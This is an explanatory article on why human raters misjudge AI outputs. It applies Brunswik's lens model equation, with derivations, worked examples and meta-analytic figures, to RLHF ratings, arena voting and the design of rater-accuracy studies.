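# Why human raters misjudge AI outputs: knowledge, consistency and task predictability

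## What it means for a rater to misjudge an AI output

A rater is a person who scores an AI system's output, such as an answer, a summary or a piece of code, or picks the better of two answers. Raters may be paid contractors, crowdworkers or visitors to a website. Companies and researchers use their ratings to train models, rank them and check their work. Raters are often wrong, and the same wrong rating can have different causes. Psychologists who study human judgment have methods for telling these causes apart, which matters because a remedy for one kind of error may do nothing for another.

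On LMArena, a public website, visitors type a question, read answers from two models and vote for the better one. An undated blog post by Surge AI, a company that sells data labelling, describes a visitor voting for the wrong answer to a question about *The Wizard of Oz*. That answer said Dorothy speaks a certain line when she first sees the Emerald City. The other answer correctly said she speaks it when she arrives in Oz.

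If the winning answer was fluent and confident, the visitor may have mistaken that for knowledge. Someone with this habit will repeat the mistake on the next confident answer. The remedy is to teach them that a confident tone reveals little about whether an answer is true.

The visitor may instead have been careless, and would have voted the other way on a different day. A lesson about tone does little for people who already know better but apply what they know inconsistently. Asking them twice, or pooling the votes of several people, helps more.

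The visitor may also have been unable to judge the answers from the text alone. The two answers contradicted each other but were both plausible, so a person who did not remember the film could not tell which was right, even by reading more closely. The visitor would have needed the script, a search engine or a friend who knew the film.

These remedies are poor substitutes for one another. If a hundred people all trust a confident tone, pooling their votes won't correct the errors this causes, and a link to the script won't help someone who judges by tone anyway. But a single vote is rarely enough to tell which remedy is needed. In Surge AI's other example, a voter preferred an answer that said a 9-inch round cake pan was the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan covers about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. The voter could have found the error with school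 arithmetic, so missing evidence wasn't the problem. Surge AI blames the answer's confident look, which is plausible, but a moment's inattention could also explain the vote.

Surge AI also reviewed 500 LMArena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, though it has a commercial interest in the quality of paid labelling and used its own opinion as the standard. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) had less at stake and checked a smaller sample of 50 random conversations from PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 crowdworkers from 75 countries described what they want from AI and then talked to chatbots and rated them. Twelve responses contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. Most errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong figure or an invented book title under a real author's name. In two cases the user picked the option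 with the most mistakes.

Twelve responses are too few to estimate an error rate, but the conversations show how much a judgement depends on the person making it. One user, an expert in Italian comics, drew on knowledge from outside the answer and kept challenging the model until it produced something the user could recognise as invented. Another asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the correct replies as propaganda.

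### Where ratings are used

Most AI companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn a model that predicts text into an assistant that people want to use. It has three steps:

1. Raters compare answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences.
3. Developers train the assistant by reinforcement learning, which shifts it towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

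*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) explains that the method relies on people usually being able to judge an answer faster than they can write an ideal one. In the third step, the reward model replaces the raters and scores answers that no rater has seen. If raters favour a confident tone, the reward model can learn to give it higher scores.

RLHF works only as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. Scalable oversight is the study of how to keep human judgment useful once they no longer can. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions of the problem. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as making effective use of limited human oversight, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires.

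Several proposals keep a human judge but change what the judge has to do. In debate, AI systems argue for and against a claim, and a person assesses the arguments rather than the task. Recursive reward modelling delegates parts of the judgment to a chain of trained evaluators that is ultimately based on human ratings. In process supervision, the judge assesses the steps that led to the final answer rather than the answer. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls it premature to rank these methods for AI agents at work, and *Comprehension Audits* reports no known documented case of a leading lab using such protocols in production.

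As a simpler form of help, McAleese and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained a model, CriticGPT, to write critiques that point out errors in an answer. They ran it on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had marked "flawless". Where the critic reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer with the critique beside it. In 24% of these cases, they found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the critic had already picked out the suspicious answers behind the 24%, and a critique can also persuade a contractor that there is a fault when there is none. Even so, the gap suggests that a second rater would have missed many of the first raters' errors without a critique pointing them out.

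People also use ratings to compare finished models. Compar:IA, a French government website, works much like LMArena, and Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 of its votes on 116 models. Answers with more bold text won more often, even after the researchers controlled for length, vocabulary and which model had written the answer. When they adjusted the ranking for all the presentation features they had measured, 36 models moved by ten places or more, but comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the adjusted ranking measured ability better. The votes alone cannot show whether bold text misleads voters or tends to accompany well-organised answers.

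### Gold labels

To say that a rater misjudged an answer, we need evidence of the answer's true quality other than the rating itself. That true quality is called the criterion, for example whether the answer is correct or whether the code does what the user asked. A gold label is the best available record of the criterion for one item, such as the result of running the code, a page of the film script, or the verdict of an expert who had time to look things up. Researchers score raters against these labels.

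*Search Arena* (2025), a study of more than 12,000 votes on AI systems that search the web, treats the winning answer as the one that suited the user better, not as the correct one. Three experts also judged a sample of 100 comparisons. Excluding ties, they agreed with the users 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This is good evidence that users do not vote at random, but it does not show how often they are right, because an expert and a user can agree on a wrong answer.

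The criterion also has to be stated. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that OpenAI asked annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to consider whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, and then reduced their feedback to a single reward signal. A rater who prefers a warm answer with a small error may have judged helpfulness well and accuracy badly. Whether that is a misjudgment depends on which of the two the rating was for, and on some tasks people share no criterion at all.

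In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark several types of error in model outputs, then carefully annotated 300 examples for each type themselves to estimate the true error rates. Compared with these gold labels, the crowdworkers undercounted factual errors, and the undercount was larger when the model answered assertively. Judged by the crowdworkers' marks alone, the assertive answers would have looked more accurate than they were.

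Gold labels can be wrong. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers rechecked 108 error marks that human annotators had placed on model-written texts and judged 45.3% of them correct. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) gives examples of published dataset labels that experts overturned, including one that marked a statement as inconsistent with its source although the statement only rephrased the source's first sentence. A rater who correctly disagrees with such a label is scored as wrong, so a poor score can reflect poor labels as well as poor rating.

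### The lens model

Raters who cannot directly observe whether an answer is correct have to infer it from the features they can observe, just as doctors infer the severity of a disease from its symptoms and forecasters infer tomorrow's weather from today's readings. The lens model, a diagram by the psychologist Egon Brunswik (1903–1955), represents this kind of inference.

The criterion is on the left of the diagram, and the judge cannot see it. The cues are in the middle. These are the features the judge can observe and use, which for an AI answer include its length, its tone, a cited source, or whether a sum adds up. The judgment is on the right. A line connects each cue to the criterion and represents the cue's validity, or how strongly it predicts the criterion. Another line connects each cue to the judgment and represents the cue's weight, or how strongly it moves the judge. Cues are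 usually also linked to each other, as when longer answers contain more bold text. A long arc joins the judgment to the criterion and represents accuracy, which researchers usually measure as the correlation between the two over many items.

Each explanation of the *Wizard of Oz* vote fits this picture. A voter who overrates a confident tone gives great weight to a cue with little validity. An inconsistent voter weights the cues differently from one occasion to the next. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues note in *Brunswik's Lens Model* that people often judge identical cues differently. If the text holds no clue to the truth, every visible cue is only weakly linked to the criterion, and no weighting would have found the right answer. In 1964 psychologists turned the picture into an equation with a term for each of these three explanations.

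*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) applies the lens model to AI ratings. It analyses 29,347 rated responses from PRISM, whose participants had first stated how much they cared about qualities such as factuality. Features the survey never mentioned, such as length, formatting and the wording of refusals, were associated with the ratings at least as strongly as the researchers' text measures of the stated qualities were. Those measures are rough, so the result does not show that people ignore what they claim to value. The study also covers only the right-hand side of the lens. It compared ratings with stated priorities rather than with a record of which responses were correct, so it cannot show whether the raters weighted the features well.

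Wolf (2003), in *Fritz Heider and Egon Brunswik*, traces Brunswik's idea of the lens to Fritz Heider, an Austrian psychologist who in 1926 compared perception to a lens that gathers scattered rays from one object and brings them together again. Brunswik published a provisional version of his model in 1934 and a full one in 1952, where he credited Heider with laying the groundwork. In his notebooks, Heider complained that Brunswik's version treated cues as separate signals and merely added them up. The complaint still applies to judgments of AI outputs, because a reader may respond to how the parts of an argument fit together rather than to a tally of its features.

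In 1955, Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik, extended the model from perception research to clinical judgment. In the study he used as an illustration, 10 clinical psychologists estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from the Rorschach test, in which patients describe what they see in inkblots. The cues were four factors scored from the patients' responses. The criterion, or gold label, was each patient's score on a standard IQ test. Across the clinicians, the median correlation between estimates and IQ scores was 0.47, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

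In *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, Dhami and Mumpower (2018) report that the best weighted sum of the same four factors correlated with IQ at only 0.48. The typical clinician, at 0.47, therefore did about as well as any fixed weighting of those cues could have done. When the clinicians could also read what the patients had said during the test, this extra evidence raised the median to 0.64 without any training.

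The median doesn't show how the clinicians differed. Some relied on invalid cues, while others neglected valid ones. But each clinician was fairly consistent. Hammond fitted a weighted sum to each clinician's judgments of 39 patients and used it to predict the same clinician's judgments of the other 39. The median correlation between the predicted and actual judgments was 0.85.

All of this depended on having the IQ scores to check judgments against. In a companion study, clinicians predicted from psychological tests how patients would respond to surgical anaesthesia, but Hammond had no objective outcome to compare with their predictions. He could compare how two judges weighed the evidence and how far they agreed, but not how accurate either was. Someone who has only preference votes on AI answers can likewise compare raters with each other but cannot tell how accurate they are.

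## The equation that splits accuracy into three parts

Hammond's clinicians estimated IQ with only moderate accuracy, but they did about as well as their four cues allowed. An accuracy score alone doesn't show this, but an equation that splits accuracy into three parts does. *Flesh on the bones* (Kaufmann, 2009) traces the equation to a group of papers from 1964. In one of them, Hursch, Hammond and Hursch argued that explaining a person's accuracy, or comparing people who face different tasks, requires knowing the limits that each task sets. Tucker then simplified their formula by adding a term for knowledge, and that version became the standard.

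### Deriving the equation

Suppose a rater has scored several hundred AI answers, each with a gold label that serves as the criterion, and a researcher has recorded the same list of cues for every answer. The algebra is easiest if the researcher first standardises the scores, labels and cues by subtracting each variable's average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. Each variable then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between any two is the average of their product over all the answers. Standardising is only a convenience, and *Comments on the "Lens Model" Equation and Analysis of Multiple-Cue Judgment Tasks* (Castellan, 1973) sets out the same model without it.

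*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), a working paper that pools five decades of lens model studies, starts from two regressions that use the same cues, X_1 to X_k. One predicts the criterion, Y_e, and the other predicts the judgment, Y_s. Here e stands for the environment and s for the subject, the person who judges. Each regression finds the cue weights that minimize the total squared error between the weighted sum of the cues and the quantity being predicted.

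Y_e = β_e1·X_1 + … + β_ek·X_k + ε_e

Y_s = β_s1·X_1 + … + β_sk·X_k + ε_s

The weighted sum in the first line is Ŷ_e, the criterion as predicted from the cues, and the one in the second line is Ŷ_s, the judgment as predicted from the cues. The last term in each line is a residual, the part the weighted sum doesn't capture.

Accuracy, r_a, is the average product of Y_e and Y_s. Replacing each of them by its prediction plus its residual and multiplying out gives four averages:

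r_a = avg(Ŷ_e·Ŷ_s) + avg(Ŷ_e·ε_s) + avg(ε_e·Ŷ_s) + avg(ε_e·ε_s)

The two middle terms are zero. A regression's residual is uncorrelated with every cue the regression used, because if any correlation remained, a slightly different weight would have made the error smaller. Both predictions are weighted sums of those cues, so neither can correlate with either residual. This is why both regressions must use the same cues.

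The average product of two quantities with a mean of zero equals their correlation times their two standard deviations. The correlation between the two predictions, Ŷ_e and Ŷ_s, is knowledge, G. The standard deviation of Ŷ_e equals task predictability, R_e, which is the correlation between the criterion, Y_e, and its prediction, Ŷ_e. The residual adds nothing to the average product of Y_e and Ŷ_e, so that average is the variance of Ŷ_e, or its standard deviation squared. To get the correlation, we divide this variance by the standard deviation of Y_e, which is 1, and by that of Ŷ_e, which leaves the standard deviation of Ŷ_e. By the same argument, the standard deviation of Ŷ_s is consistency, R_s. The first average is therefore G·R_e·R_s.

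That leaves the two residuals. In each regression, the variance of the prediction and the variance of the residual add up to 1, so the residuals have standard deviations of √(1−R_e²) and √(1−R_s²). The correlation between them is residual agreement, C. Putting the pieces together:

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* describes the equation as a mathematical identity, which means it holds for any judge and any list of cues. It doesn't assume that raters add up cues in their heads, so it also describes the knowledge, consistency and accuracy of someone who scores answers by gut feeling.

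Task predictability is the accuracy that the best weighted sum of the listed cues would reach. It depends on the task and the cues, whoever does the rating. Kirlik and Strauss (2003), in *A Systems Perspective on Situation Awareness I*, illustrate such a limit with a coin tossed in a locked room. People outside the room will guess right half the time on average, however skilled they are.

Consistency is how closely a weighted sum can reproduce the rater's own judgments. It falls below 1 if the rater scores similar answers differently or steadily uses something the weighted sum leaves out. Knowledge is how closely the two weighted sums agree, and it depends on the proportions between the weights rather than their size. If a source deserves three times the weight of good prose and the rater weights it that way, knowledge is perfect even if the rater is erratic. Much of the literature calls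 accuracy "achievement" and knowledge "matching".

### A rater with two cues

An invented example shows how the terms combine. The criterion is an answer's accuracy, as judged by an expert who had time to check it. The two cues on the list are support from a checked source and polish, meaning how well written and presented the answer is. The cues are uncorrelated, so a well-supported answer is no more likely than any other to be polished. Support has a validity of 0.6 and polish 0.2, but the rater gives more weight to polish (0.6) than to support (0.3). Residual agreement is zero.

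With uncorrelated, standardised cues, each cue's regression weight is simply its correlation with the criterion or the judgment, and the variance of a weighted sum is the sum of the squared weights. This gives:

R_e = √(0.6² + 0.2²) = √0.40 = 0.632

R_s = √(0.3² + 0.6²) = √0.45 = 0.671

G = (0.6·0.3 + 0.2·0.6) / (0.632·0.671) = 0.30 / 0.424 = 0.707

r_a = 0.707·0.632·0.671 = 0.30

Knowledge, G, can also be shown on a graph with support on one axis and polish on the other. The two validities are the coordinates of one arrow, and the rater's two weights are the coordinates of another. G is the cosine of the angle between the arrows, and here that angle is 45 degrees. G would be 1 if the arrows pointed the same way and 0 if they were at right angles.

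All three parts contribute to the rater's low accuracy of 0.30. The table gives the accuracy the rater would reach if a remedy perfected one or two parts and changed nothing else. Task predictability stays at 0.632 throughout.

| Rater | Knowledge (G) | Consistency (R_s) | Accuracy (r_a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.707 | 0.671 | 0.300 |
| Perfectly consistent | 0.707 | 1 | 0.447 |
| Perfect knowledge | 1 | 0.671 | 0.424 |
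| Both | 1 | 1 | 0.632 |

The perfectly consistent rater still favours polish over support by two to one, and does so every time. The rater with perfect knowledge correctly favours support by three to one, but is as inconsistent as before. Either improvement alone leaves accuracy well short of 0.632. Because the terms multiply, making both improvements adds more than the sum of their separate gains. Perfect consistency alone adds 0.147 to accuracy and perfect knowledge alone adds 0.124, but together they add 0.332.

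No training or averaging can raise this rater's accuracy above 0.632 as long as support and polish are the only cues. Suppose the answers also contain sums, and whether the sums add up is a third cue, with a validity of 0.4 and unrelated to the other two. Task predictability, which limits every rater's accuracy, rises to √(0.40 + 0.16), or 0.748. But if this rater never checks the sums, their accuracy remains exactly 0.30. Their knowledge drops from 0.707 to 0.60 because they now give no weight to a cue that deserves some.

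Researchers also use two of the products inside the equation. One is G·R_s, which leaves out the task's predictability and describes the rater's skill. In the two-cue example it is 0.474, the accuracy the rater would reach if the cues fully determined the criterion. It allows a fairer comparison between someone who rates simple arithmetic and someone who rates medical advice, since the medical rater may score lower only because the task is less predictable.

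The other product, G·R_e, is the accuracy of a formula that applies the rater's own weights, right or wrong, in the same way to every answer. In the example it is 0.447, which matches the second row of the table. Psychologists call replacing a judge with such a formula "bootstrapping". The idea is directly relevant to reward models, which also learn from a rater's judgments and then apply what they have learned without the rater's inconsistency.

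### What residual agreement contains

The example set C to zero, which is right if the rater's residual is pure noise, because noise is uncorrelated with anything about the answers. Karelaia and Hogarth say C can differ from zero when the researcher's list omits a cue or when people use cues in a nonlinear way.

In the first case, a cue is missing from the researcher's list. Suppose the rater does check the sums and gives them a weight of 0.4, equal to their validity, but the researcher has recorded only support and polish. The sums add 0.4·0.4, or 0.16, to the original accuracy of 0.30, which brings it to 0.46. Their effect ends up in the residuals of both of the researcher's regressions, so the three main terms don't change and the extra accuracy appears as a C of 0.28. If the researcher then adds the sums to the list, accuracy stays at 0.46 because the rater's judgments haven't changed,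 but C drops to zero, task predictability rises to 0.748, consistency to 0.781 and knowledge to 0.787.

So the three parts describe a rater relative to a list of cues, and a short list can make a careful rater look erratic. The rater who checks the sums seemed to have a consistency of 0.671 only because the researcher didn't know what the rater was looking at. A C of zero doesn't rule this out. If a rater consistently prefers something irrelevant to accuracy, such as British spelling, and the list omits it, consistency will look lower than it is and C will stay at zero. If the rater rewards an unlisted feature that goes with worse answers, C will be negative.

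Nonlinear use of a cue has a similar effect. If the best answers are of medium length and the rater knows this, the rater will mark down answers that are too short or too long. A regression that can only add or subtract points in proportion to length will miss this pattern in both the criterion and the judgment. The two then share a curve that neither weighted sum captures, so C is positive.

Karelaia and Hogarth also point out that people may rely on different cues on different occasions, such as checking the source when there is one and the arithmetic when there isn't. This can be sensible, but a single set of weights per person can't represent it, so some of it will look like inconsistency. This is a statistical version of Heider's complaint that Brunswik merely added up the cues.

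Most researchers treat C as small enough to ignore. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) leaves it out because earlier work put its average at 0.08. Karelaia and Hogarth report an average of 0.05, though they set C to zero for experiments that did not report it. They considered this reasonable because experimenters often generate the criterion from the listed cues.

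C averaged 0.03 when experimenters gave people the cue values, 0.13 when people had to find or infer the cues themselves, and 0.17 among experts. People rating AI answers aren't given a list of cue values, so the higher figures are probably the better guide. Their effect on accuracy is still modest. With the experts' average task predictability of 0.74 and consistency of 0.83, a C of 0.17 contributes about 0.06 to an average accuracy of 0.49.

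An unlisted cue can also determine whether the steady copy is more accurate than the original rater. In the example with the sums, the rater scores 0.46 and the two-cue copy scores 0.447, because the copy's greater consistency doesn't fully make up for leaving out the arithmetic check.

### Typical values

Karelaia and Hogarth's 2007 working paper covers almost 320,000 individual judgments in 259 task environments from 78 papers. In each environment, people predicted something that researchers could check. Accuracy averaged 0.55 and ranged from slightly below zero to a perfect 1. The three parts had similar averages, with 0.81 for knowledge, 0.80 for consistency and 0.79 for task predictability. Each average is fairly high, but their product, 0.81·0.80·0.79, is only 0.51.

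The 2008 published version of *Determinants of linear judgment* uses a different sample of 249 environments from 86 papers, so its figures differ from the working paper's. Kaufmann and Athanasou's *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation* found a mean accuracy of 0.42, lower than the working paper's, from 29 studies with 1,032 people and 43 judgment tasks.

Most of the gap between 0.55 and 0.42 probably comes from practice. In 186 of the working paper's 259 environments, people judged several blocks of cases and could learn as they went, often with feedback, and the averages use their last block. Kaufmann's dissertation and the later analysis by Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann excluded learning and feedback studies. Without its learning environments, the working paper's average accuracy drops to 0.44, and Kaufmann quotes 0.41 for tasks without learning in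 the published version, so the four analyses then agree quite well.

| Sample | r_a | G | R_s | R_e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007, all environments | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007, without learning | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| *Determinants of linear judgment*, 2008, without learning | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, 2013, 49 tasks | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
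| The same tasks, corrected for measurement error | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

For the last row, Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann corrected their figures for noise in the criterion and in the judgments, partly using published data on how closely professionals repeat their own judgments. The corrected figures estimate how accurate people would be without that noise. A company that trains a model on ratings also trains it on the noise, so the uncorrected 0.39 is more relevant to the company.

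None of these people rated AI outputs, but the rows without learning are the closer comparison, because someone who votes on LMArena usually leaves without finding out which answer was right. In the working paper, knowledge averaged 0.88 in environments with two or three cues and 0.71 in those with more. The second figure is also the closer comparison, because an AI answer has far more than three features that a reader might respond to.

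Across the environments in the working paper, accuracy correlated 0.77 with knowledge, 0.52 with consistency and 0.40 with task predictability. Karelaia and Hogarth conclude that predictability limits accuracy but explains little of why accuracy differs between their environments. That conclusion may not carry over to AI outputs. Four in five of their environments were laboratory studies, where the experimenters could choose how predictable to make the task, and average predictability barely differed between the kinds of task they compared. Questions put to a chatbot, however, range from sums that anyone can check to claims where nothing in the text of the answer indicates whether they are true.

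The equation can help explain why accuracy is low in a particular field. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann found the lowest accuracy, 0.22, in psychology, in tasks such as predicting violence. Task predictability in psychology was 0.68 and consistency 0.79, both close to the averages for all fields, but knowledge was only 0.38, against 0.63 overall. On these figures, accuracy was low because the judges consistently used the wrong weights, not because the tasks were unusually hard to predict or the judges were erratic. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest improving the judges' knowledge. The psychology figure for knowledge is rough, because it rests on nine tasks and 105 people.

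### Leniency and the seven components

A correlation measures whether two sets of scores go up and down together. It does not change if a rater adds two points to every score, or doubles every score's distance from the average. Kirlik and Strauss give an example in which two sets of distance estimates for the same aircraft average 11 and 80 miles, yet both correlate perfectly with the true distances. A uniformly lenient rater can therefore have an r_a of 1.

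When one rater compares two answers, leniency doesn't affect the comparison because it favours both equally. It does matter when a developer wants to know what share of answers contain errors, or releases a model only if its average score passes a threshold. It also matters when different raters score different models, because the model with the more lenient rater will look better. The crowdworkers in Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo's study undercounted factual errors, so a developer relying on them would have underestimated how often the answers were wrong, even if the crowdworkers had ranked them perfectly.

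Weather forecasters have a measure that includes such biases. The skill score, which Murphy developed in 1988, compares a judge's mean squared error (the average squared distance between judgment and truth) with the error of someone who gives the criterion's average value every time:

SS = 1 − MSE of the judge / MSE of always giving the average

A perfect judge scores 1, a judge no better than the constant guess scores 0, and a worse one scores below zero. Let M_s and M_e be the means of the judgments and the criterion, and σ_s and σ_e their standard deviations, all in the original units. The judge's mean squared error is then (M_s − M_e)² + σ_s² + σ_e² − 2·r_a·σ_s·σ_e, and the constant guess has an error of σ_e². Dividing one by the other and rearranging gives Murphy's decomposition:

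SS = r_a² − (r_a − σ_s/σ_e)² − ((M_s − M_e)/σ_e)²

The middle term is conditional bias, a mismatch between how widely the judge spreads the scores and how much the judge knows. The last term is unconditional bias, which is leniency or harshness. Because both terms can only reduce the skill score, Murphy and Epstein, in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, treat a squared correlation as a measure of potential rather than actual skill.

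The two-cue rater has a potential skill of 0.30², or 0.09. Suppose the rater and the expert both use a ten-point scale, and each set of scores has a standard deviation of two points. Conditional bias is then (0.30 − 1)², or 0.49, and the skill score is −0.40. If the rater is also one point too generous on average, unconditional bias subtracts another 0.25, which lowers the score to −0.65. Giving every answer the expert's average score would produce smaller errors than this rater's scores. A rater who knows so little should stay close to the average. If this one reduced the standard deviation of the scores to 0.6 points and dropped the extra point, the skill score would rise to the full 0.09.

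The skill score requires the judgments and the criterion to be in the same units. It suits raters who estimate the chance that an answer is correct, or who fill in the same marking scheme as an expert. It has no obvious use for votes between two answers, because such votes can't be too high or too low. It also implicitly penalises errors in both directions alike, which Karelaia and Hogarth see as a limitation of the lens model equation. When someone screens answers for dangerous advice, passing a bad answer may do far more harm than rejecting a good one.

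In 1990 Stewart combined the two formulas by replacing the correlation in the first term of the skill score with G·R_e·R_s, leaving out residual agreement because it is usually negligible. Stewart and Lusk (1994), in *Seven components of judgmental forecasting skill*, then split task predictability and consistency into two stages each, bringing the total to seven components. The table lists their names for the components and explains what each means for someone who rates AI answers.

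| Component | For a rater of AI answers |
|---|---|
| Environmental predictability | How far the underlying evidence, such as the full text of a source, settles whether the answer is right |
| Fidelity of the information system | How much of that evidence survives in what the rating page displays |
| Match between environment and forecaster | Knowledge (G) |
| Reliability of information acquisition | Whether the rater reads the same cue the same way each time |
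| Reliability of information processing | Whether the rater turns what they noticed into a score the same way each time |
| Conditional bias | Whether the scores spread too widely, or too little, for how much the rater knows |
| Unconditional bias | Whether the scores are too high or too low on average |

Task predictability becomes the product of the first two components. Kirlik and Strauss give the example of a submarine, whose sensors collect data from the sea and whose display presents the data to an operator. Information can get lost at either point. In the two-cue example, suppose that the full source documents would predict accuracy at 0.79, while the excerpts on the rating page, together with polish, predict it at 0.632. Fidelity is then 0.632/0.79, or 0.80. Showing the full documents would raise the rater's ceiling to 0.79, but no redesign of the page could raise it further.

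Consistency splits in the same way, into how reliably the rater notices cues (acquisition) and how reliably the rater weighs them (information processing). To separate the two, a researcher has to record what the rater noticed, for instance by asking whether the source supported the answer before asking for a score. Suppose these notes predict the two-cue rater's scores at 0.90. Information processing is then fairly reliable, and the reliability of acquisition is 0.671/0.90, or 0.745. Most of this rater's inconsistency comes from misreading the evidence, so clearer excerpts would probably help more than a fixed formula for turning notes into scores.

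Failing to notice information counts as inconsistency only when it is erratic. For example, a rater who opens the source on some days and not on others is unreliable at acquiring information. If a rater never opens it, their acquisition is reliable in this sense, but the source has no weight in their judgments. The loss of accuracy then appears under knowledge, even if the rater knows that sources matter.

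## How to estimate the three parts from rating data

To estimate the terms of the equation for real raters, a researcher needs gold labels, coded cues and many judgments per rater, all for the same outputs, and should collect some judgments twice. None of the studies discussed so far that had people rate AI outputs reports every term. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, for example, had no gold labels.

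*The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses' risk assessment judgements* (Yang, Thompson and colleagues, 2013) is a worked example from medicine. In the study, 34 experienced nurses and 63 nursing students each judged, yes or no, whether the patients in 25 cases were at risk of sudden deterioration. They used five cues: blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and level of consciousness. The study includes most of the steps a study of AI raters would need, and it had several of the usual problems.

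### Sampling outputs and finding gold labels

The researcher should start with outputs from actual use, because invented examples can combine cues in ways that don't occur in practice. Yang and colleagues drew their cases from the records of 673 emergency admissions to one hospital, so each heart rate appeared with the same patient's actual blood pressure.

Real samples often contain few failures, which give a regression little information. Yang and colleagues therefore picked ten patients who had deteriorated and ten who hadn't, and repeated five of the 20. Balancing the sample helps the regression but changes the correlations. Suppose a rater's scores average one standard deviation higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. The scores correlate 0.45 with correctness if half the answers are wrong, but only 0.21 if 5% are wrong, although the rater is equally skilled. A researcher who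 oversamples errors should weight the answers back to their real proportions before reporting accuracy.

How raters see the outputs also matters. The nurses judged cases on paper and then, about a week later, judged the same cases presented on a computerised mannequin in a mock ward, with a bedside monitor and recorded moans. Their average accuracy was 0.55 on paper and 0.50 with the mannequin. Consistency barely changed, while knowledge fell from 0.72 to 0.69, a borderline statistically significant drop. Someone who reads AI answers in a spreadsheet may judge them differently from someone who reads them in a chat window.

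*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) draws on a review of 132 publications on annotation quality and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. Before asking crowdworkers how clear websites' terms of service were, one researcher had to decide whether to strip the web formatting. Stripping it would have removed bold type and font sizes, which can affect how clear a page is, but leaving the code in would have made the text harder to read.

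The next requirement is a set of gold labels that do not depend on the raters. Yang and colleagues counted a patient as at risk if the patient later died, needed resuscitation or went into intensive or high-dependency care. Kaufmann and colleagues describe another study in which physicians judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease from biopsy slides, and the criterion was how many months each patient survived. For AI outputs, the nearest equivalents come from running the code or checking a claim against its source.

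Harvey and colleagues report that many annotation teams instead treat the majority verdict of their annotators as the truth. This hides any error the annotators share, such as trusting a confident tone, and makes their knowledge look excellent.

Gold labels usually cover only some of the outputs. Harvey and colleagues' interviewees warned that labels for an unrepresentative subset will miss problems in the rest. With AI answers, it is tempting to label whatever is easiest to check, such as sums and dates. Raters can often check those themselves, so an estimate of task predictability based on these labels will be too high for the chatbot's other answers.

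The ratings and the gold labels also have to measure the same thing. Harvey and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where the instructions don't settle what the label should be, from impossibility, where the item doesn't contain enough information. Impossibility is low task predictability in the equation. Ambiguity is harder to assign to one of the three parts, because a rater who takes "good" to mean "friendly" will seem to have poor knowledge of accuracy when the instructions are at fault.

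### Coding cues and collecting judgments

Software can count words or bold phrases, but a person or a model has to decide whether a cited source supports a claim. Whoever codes the cues shouldn't know the gold label, because knowing that an answer is wrong may make its argument seem weaker.

Yang and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of five to ten cases per cue, so a list of ten cues requires each rater to judge 50 to 100 outputs. They say the 20 different patients in their own study were too few for five cues, partly because the cues were strongly correlated. They had kept the number of patients low so that more nurses would take part and none would get bored.

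Public voting sites, by contrast, collect a great many votes but often very few from each person. A researcher can fit one regression to everyone's votes, but its weights then describe the crowd, not individual voters. If half the voters like bold text and the other half dislike it just as much, the crowd's weight for bold text is zero, and its votes will look inconsistent even if every voter is perfectly consistent.

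Raters should see some outputs twice, without warning. The nurses saw their five repeated patients mixed in with the rest. For *ChainNet* (2024), a dataset of metaphors and related word meanings, each of three annotators relabelled 100 words after six weeks. If the gap is short, raters may remember their first answer and repeat it, which makes them look more consistent than they are. If it is long, their standards may have changed. Harvey and colleagues say researchers have not agreed on how long to wait.

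Repeats also cost money, and *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) points out that they lengthen sessions, which can make annotators tired and careless. Few researchers use repeats, and one of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees, who had managed annotation projects, doubted that anyone ever had. Abercrombie and colleagues (2025), cited by Harvey and colleagues, found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers (0.07%) in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology, reported retest agreement. Many of those papers presumably collected no annotations, so the share is higher among those that could have reported it.

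### Fitting and testing the regressions

The researcher then fits the equation's two regressions for each rater. The four terms should reproduce the rater's accuracy exactly. If they don't, the data or the code contains a mistake.

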